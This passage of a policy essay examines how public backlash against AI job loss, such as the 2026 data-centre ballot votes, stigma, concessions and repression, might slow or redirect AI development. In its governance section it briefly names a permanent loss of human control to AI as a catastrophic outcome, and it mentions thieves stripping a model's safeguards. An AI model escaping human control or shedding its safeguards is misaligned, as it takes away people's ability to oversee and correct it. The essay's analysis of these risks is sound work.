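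His most distinctive idea is the "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological singularity. He compares it to a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who believe that superhuman AI is close might react strongly enough to redirect its development or even prevent it, in which case their prediction would turn out to be false. The reaction has to be powerful enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and delays don't qualify.

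The votes against data centres and the attacks of 2026 support part of this, since they came while unemployment was low. But they fall well short of a social singularity as Jedlička defines it, because AI development got faster.

The comparison with a bank run is also weak because every withdrawal directly weakens the bank, while many people who expect superhuman AI invest in it or try to build it before a rival does. Jedlička recognises that people may speed the technology up as well as hold it back, but he gives no way to tell which will happen. He also thinks a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, so his theory is very hard to refute. His historical examples, the Luddites and the Swing rioters, show that workers resist, but the government defeated both groups with troops.

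He is more convincing on differences between countries. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Even if people everywhere lose the same jobs, they may revolt in one place, vote in another and stay quiet in a third. Scenarios that end in the same disempowerment everywhere need an explanation of why none of these differences lasts.

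Jedlička and Kulveit's group may be describing different periods. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. A revolt that comes early enough would face a government that still needs people.

### Whether there is a window for revolt

If workers' leverage falls as unemployment rises, the displaced might be most powerful partway through the rise. Early on there are too few of them, and later nobody needs the work of the people whose support they would depend on.

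As a crude illustration, suppose machines have taken over a fraction u of all work, including police and military work. The displaced are then a fraction u of the workforce, and people still do a fraction 1 − u of the work that keeps the country running. If the strength of a revolt depends on both, it is proportional to

u × (1 − u)

The strength of a revolt is 0.09 when machines do 10% of the work, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. If a revolt needs a strength of at least 0.16 to threaten the government, it can do so only while machines do between 20% and 80% of the work.

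How long this window stays open depends on the speed of automation. At 5 percentage points a year, it stays open for 12 years, which is long enough for people to organise, lose a few times and try again. At 20 points a year, it opens after one year and closes after four. At that speed, given the delays in the earlier timeline, the government's new policy would arrive just after the window closed, when the government could safely cancel it.

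The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people who still have jobs would side with those who don't. If AI takes office work first, the people with the most leverage halfway through the transition would be soldiers, police officers, electricians and lorry drivers. An electrician benefiting from the boom in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario could shut down a data centre more easily than a redundant lawyer could, but would have much less reason to do it until robots improved enough to threaten electricians' jobs.

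Automation might not replace office workers before soldiers and police. A government that feared an uprising could buy machines for its police and army while most clerks were still at work. An uprising could then become unwinnable before unemployment was high enough to cause one. Human soldiers might also remain long after most office jobs had gone, because generals are cautious or because voters insist on it, and that would give the unemployed more time to act. Statistics on office jobs are therefore a poor guide to how long an uprising could still succeed, and figures on how many armed people a government still needs would be more useful.

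## How unrest could change the governance of AI

People who can't overthrow a government can still change how it deals with AI. The claim that the run-up to a singularity is dangerous has two final steps. People's reaction must affect AI developers or governments, and it must make a catastrophe more likely, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of control to AI or to whoever commands it. A reaction that only delays AI may even make people safer.

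Unrest, or the wider backlash around it, could affect the outcome through six channels:

1. Bans, moratoria and lost investment slow development.
2. Rules hit visible targets, such as data centres, instead of dangerous systems.
3. Governments make concessions, such as transfers or shared ownership.
4. Governments turn to surveillance, repression and emergency powers.
5. Development moves to less restrictive places, or governments speed it up to compete.
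6. Threats to staff and sites make companies more secretive.

Most of the recent evidence concerns bans and data centres, and the best of it comes from the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

### The midterm elections

J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against development. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts of power and five that banned them outright. All seven Illinois votes went against development, though some were only advisory. The total depends on which measures are included. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Economics count of 46 measures that had passed or were about to.

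The issue also affected larger races. In an NBC exit poll cited by Rike and Buchanan, 56% of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wants to end a tax break for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the Texas governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet.

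This is good evidence that a backlash can affect people in power. It is much weaker evidence about displaced workers, because unemployment was about 4% and most voters had other complaints. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. Fear of losing jobs to AI contributed to the general hostility, but nobody has measured how many votes it changed.

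A month after the vote, its main legal effects were still local. A town's ban applies only inside the town, and most of the people who promised statewide action don't take office until January 2027. Cameron quotes Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, who said the AI buildout "was on the ballot this year, and it lost". But Aliaga also noted that earlier attempts to slow construction had either been temporary or "struggled to advance". *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a great many subpoenas. Subpoenas can force companies to reveal what they know about their systems, which could matter more for safety than where they build data centres.

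### How much a backlash can slow AI

Developers need data centres to train and run AI models, so fewer data centres should mean slower progress. Before the election, however, local opposition had barely reduced construction. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports more than 300 local moratoria. Local governments passed 173 of them in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Yet the industry could add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Nearly half of that capacity was at an advanced stage of construction, and developers had signed $1 trillion in leases.

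The largest delay that Davis and Olson quantified was in New York, where the governor's pause on environmental permits for larger sites held up nearly 1 gigawatt, or about 2% of what the industry may add in 2027. In New Mexico, the software company Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost of delays to a $165 billion project. The project faced local opposition but also had trouble getting permits and electricity, so it is hard to say how much of any delay the protesters caused.

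The election could have a larger effect later. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites one estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that half of proposed additions could face stricter local scrutiny. The day after the vote, JPMorgan told clients that companies' spending plans would change little in the short term and that the real effect might begin in 2028, according to *海外研选* (中金在线, 2026), a Chinese digest of bank research.

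If superhuman AI arrives in 2027, as in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, restrictions that begin to work in 2028 will be too late to slow its development. If it is ten years away, they could affect its development for most of that time.

Even a large cut in construction might cause only a modest delay. Under the assumptions of *AI 2027*, AI that triples the pace of work on algorithms doubles the speed of total progress. If a backlash then halves the growth of computing power, total progress falls from 2 to (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 times its original speed. Progress that would have taken three years would then take about three years and five months. The true delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

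Investors could slow AI more than voters do. American technology shares lost about $3 trillion in value just after the election, and President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus think doubts about profits mattered more. In mid-October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 17% that month. AI companies could still raise money despite the backlash. On 19 November Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press.

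Whether a delay lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how people use it. Researchers could use five extra months to test a dangerous model properly, or a legislature could use them to finish writing a law, but it is also possible that neither would happen.

MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarce computing to have the useful side effect of pushing companies to spend less on training new models and more on running existing ones for customers. They think this would ease a race that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can safely leave. It would probably also lower the risk, since new and more dangerous abilities come mostly from new models.

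The argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a better model costs $10 billion to train and takes $15 billion of profit from any rival that doesn't train one. Both companies train, neither gains on the other, and each is $10 billion poorer. If scarcity raises the cost to $13 billion, both still have to train, and they stop only when it passes $15 billion. AI also does a growing share of AI research, so a company that spends less on training could use the spare computing power to run thousands of automated researchers.

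### Miller's case for a moral backlash

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that disgust could slow AI more than permits do. In a 2023 essay on whether AGI will arrive by 2043, he predicted a peaceful worldwide movement that treats AI research as evil. It would cut off four things that developers need:

- Researchers would leave, because friends and families would be ashamed of them.
- Investors would avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco and weapons.
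- Suppliers, from chip sellers to law firms, would refuse to work with AI companies.
- Governments would find it much easier to agree on bans, as they did with chemical weapons and human cloning.

Unemployment is the first trigger on Miller's list. He expected AI to replace lawyers, accountants and engineers before manual workers, and pointed out that professionals who lose their jobs have spare time, often some savings, and children whose prospects they worry about. He thought they would probably turn against AI within 5 to 20 years. The essay was mainly a forecast, but Miller hoped that stigma around AI could delay AGI until people knew whether anyone could make it safe.

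The 2026 elections support part of Miller's forecast. Morgan Stanley warned in August that "capital alone no longer clears a site", according to Fortune (2026), and told investors to count community resistance as a cost, like land or power. Towns have therefore begun to behave like the reluctant suppliers Miller describes. Investors and chipmakers have not, but the earliest date in his forecast is 2028.

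Stigma could also make AI companies less careful. Miller observes that researchers in other stigmatised fields have become a self-selected group who don't mind disapproval. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 30 of whom worry a lot about safety. If half of those 30 leave because the work has become shameful, but only a tenth of the others do, the share who worry a lot about safety falls from 30% to about 19%. Having fewer researchers would slow the company down, but a larger proportion of them would ignore warnings.

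Miller wants the movement to stay peaceful because he thinks violence almost always discredits a cause. In a discussion below the essay, he wrote that the stigma should be strong enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so strong that researchers get hurt. One reader doubted that anybody could control stigma that precisely. Granovetter's model of riots supports this doubt, since a few people with very low thresholds can turn violent in a mostly peaceful movement. The reader also feared that people would not realize AI threatened everyone's job until shortly before it could take them all, when they would have little power left.

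### Rules that aim at buildings

A data centre is large, noisy and close to home, while a dangerous AI model is a file on somebody else's computer. It isn't surprising that voters go after the building. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% who would oppose a nuclear plant, according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*

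The Ohio limit of 25 megawatts rules out a 30-megawatt site that stores family photographs but allows a 20-megawatt site that runs a model able to help terrorists make a virus. A limit on electricity also doesn't require anyone to test a model, report an accident or protect a model from thieves.

Rules on data centres may still have some value for safety. The computing power used to train a model is one of the best guides to how capable it is, and chips and power lines are much easier to find than software. A national limit on the largest training sites could therefore crudely restrict the most capable models. A town's limit does this badly because the developer can build the same site in the next county.

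The larger effect may be on politicians' attention. A governor who has stopped three data centres can tell voters that the AI problem is under control, and a legislature has limited time for technology bills. But the fight has also put people into office who owe AI companies nothing. Cameron quotes Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, who think the results may lead to policy shifts in "the broader tech sector itself". If those shifts include mandatory testing, the dispute over electricity bills will have unintentionally lowered the risk.

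### Concessions

Governments can try to calm people by giving them some of the gains from AI, and there is reasonable evidence from India and elsewhere that transfers can reduce violence. In their strategy for superintelligence, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat automation as a matter of political stability, because they think a country in turmoil can't compete with its rivals. They therefore propose taxing AI services and returning some of the money to the public as rebates.

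Payments funded by a tax on AI services could be disappointingly small at first. If Americans and their employers spent $1 trillion a year on these services, a 10% tax would raise $100 billion, or about $370 for each of the country's 270 million adults. If only 10 million displaced workers received the money, each would get $10,000. Revenue could also fall over time if AI services become very cheap, a problem that Growiec and colleagues find with taxes on AI use.

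Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also see that a government can stop paying once it no longer fears anyone, much as in Acemoglu's model of broken promises. They therefore suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could switch on the share or lease it to others, so people could withhold computing power as workers withhold labour.

This is an ingenious answer to the loss of leverage, but a strike by keyholders would face a free-rider problem. If a million people out of 270 million refused to lease their share, the supply would fall by less than 0.4%, and the strikers would lose their lease income while everyone else kept theirs. A government that controlled the buildings could also replace the locks.

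Concessions should lower the risk of violent unrest. Their effect on the risk from AI is less clear, because people who live on the profits of AI have a reason to want more of it. A voter who pays the rent by leasing out computing power might oppose a pause in AI development even after a serious accident. Shared ownership could weaken the public pressure that Miller counts on.

### We Must Act Now

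Concessions sometimes come before riots. The July 2026 open letter on AI and the economy had more than 200 signers, including 16 Nobel laureates, who wanted leaders to prepare in advance. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) gives the letter's aims as deepening research and beginning to build policies so that AI complements human abilities. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argued that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

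The most obvious objection to the letter is that it lacks concrete steps. It has only four sentences, and in the most specific one the signatories ask leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" (Associated Press, *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reads it as an admission that economists are working without enough information. A more detailed letter would surely have had fewer signatures, since someone who wants a basic income and someone who wants wage subsidies can both support "institutions".

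The signers also don't represent a consensus among economists. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that a month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Half expected no net change, five net losses and three net growth. Still, preparing for a disaster that most experts don't expect can make sense if the disaster would be severe and preparing takes few resources.

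Another difficulty is that some signers profit from the technology. They include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Eric Schmidt, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*. Their support could help to get laws passed, but it commits them to little until somebody proposes a particular tax. Daron Acemoglu signed because he wants to redirect AI to benefit workers. Companies that save money by replacing people have little reason to support that change unless a government changes their incentives.

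### The White House accord

Eleven weeks after the letter, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", now his administration's official name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). None of the reported commitments deals with job loss, whether through retraining, wage insurance or money for displaced workers.

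The accord could slightly lower the risk of catastrophe if outside auditors find dangerous faults that a company has missed or hidden. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president made clear at the signing that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

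Five weeks later, voters turned against data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. Many were thinking of their electricity bills, so we can't conclude that they did this because the accord did not mention jobs. But people who were afraid of losing their jobs to AI had no federal policy to support or oppose, and the local planning vote was one of the few places where they could express that fear.

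### Repression and emergency powers

A government can also answer unrest with force, as the British government did against the Luddites. AI would make this easier because software can scan a whole country's messages and track faces through a crowd. This work once required many informers, who might change sides.

There is little evidence so far of governments using such powers against opponents of AI. The attacks of 2026 led to ordinary criminal cases, although prosecutors might yet treat one of them as domestic terrorism. A wave of attacks could change that quickly, and surveillance would then catch far more critics than attackers. About 45 million American workers worry about losing their jobs to technology. If 100 of them were going to attack a data centre, a monitoring system that classified 99% of people correctly would identify 99 of the attackers and wrongly flag about 450,000 others.

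Of the six channels, repression could most clearly raise the risk of catastrophe. Employees and journalists are among the people most likely to reveal that an AI system is dangerous, and a government that regards criticism of AI as extremism would be likely to target them. Rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers could also keep their emergency powers permanently. This political disaster could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted.

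Emergency powers might occasionally help. A president who could order a company to switch off a model within an hour might stop an accident that a court would take weeks to address. Such a power is safer if it applies to machines and companies rather than crowds and expires unless a legislature renews it, but frightened governments often don't draft laws that carefully.

Repression could also target AI developers. Miller imagines a world where people report them to the police as they would report human traffickers, and where the FBI treats AGI research as a leading threat. He sees this as a way to enforce a ban without a huge government apparatus. Neighbours would still be spying on one another, though, and a ban that depended on this could be hard to correct if it were mistaken.

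### Whether someone else gets there first

Vinge argued that bans only let a competitor make the advance first, and he applied the same reasoning to safety rules. He argued that any rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine harmless would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

Developers can move within the United States. Investors told Axios that they could build in plenty of other states (*Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*, 2026), much as the woollen trade moved to Yorkshire when workers elsewhere resisted machines. Moving to another state makes a local ban less effective but adds little danger, since the same company builds the same system under the same federal law. Axios also suggests that the local fights could become national, for example if the governor of a state that restricts data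 centres runs for president.

A move abroad is more worrying, because the new host might be less careful. A delay at home gives up the lead only if it lasts longer than the lead. If a country is 12 months ahead and a backlash delays it by 5 months, it still finishes 7 months before its rival, but if the backlash delays it by 18 months, the rival finishes 6 months earlier. Even the shorter delay could reduce safety. A cautious government might have wanted to use the full 12 months to test the final system, and after 5 months of waiting for building permits it would have only 7 left.

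Governments have kept bans on chemical weapons and human cloning fairly well, as Miller points out, which is some evidence against Vinge's view. But those technologies offered much less money and power than AI does, so they aren't close comparisons. Advanced AI is also harder to build in secret than Vinge may have expected in 1993, because it takes huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. Two or three governments could restrict the supply if they agreed, and a strong backlash in each of their countries would give them a reason to.

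Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a different reason to doubt that the less careful competitor would simply win. They expect a state to sabotage any project that might give a rival overwhelming power, starting with spies and hackers and using missiles only in an extreme case. A country that slowed down under public pressure could still keep others from racing ahead in this way. That offers little reassurance, because sabotage might fail or lead to a war.

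Governments can also respond to a backlash by pushing AI development harder. On the day of the accord, Trump backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), even though opposition to them had been growing for months. Officials who believe voters will soon stop them have a reason to approve as many projects as possible first, and companies have the same reason to start construction early. A widely expected backlash could therefore speed AI up for a year or two before slowing it down.

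Vinge himself thought people had some influence over the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". So even on his view, a backlash could do some good if it changed how developers build AI, though he was unsure which nudges were right.

### Threats and secrecy

A company whose staff are threatened may take their names off research papers and stop disclosing where its computers are. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in 2025 after a warning about one man. After enough attacks, companies might move their most important work to guarded sites, possibly under military protection.

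Some of this would make everyone safer, because the locks and background checks that protect employees from attackers also help to stop thieves from copying a powerful model and removing its safeguards. The danger is that outsiders would find out less about what the models can do. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's findings to avoid helping competitors, and a threat to employees' lives would give a company a much more sympathetic reason to redact findings.

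Secrecy also changes who works on safety and whom they can talk to. A researcher at a guarded site can't easily ask a university colleague to check a worrying result. A leak like the one in *AI 2027* becomes less likely when few people have access and all of them feel under attack.

There is no good evidence yet that the attacks of 2026 have made AI companies more secretive about their models. Any effect would be hard to detect, because the companies had commercial reasons for secrecy long before the attacks. But they can protect their staff without withholding information about their models. A company can conceal where its researchers live and still publish its test results, or show them to auditors who agree to keep staff names private. Legislators who want to protect staff from violence could write this distinction between personal details and model information into law, before threatened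 companies decide for themselves how much to disclose.
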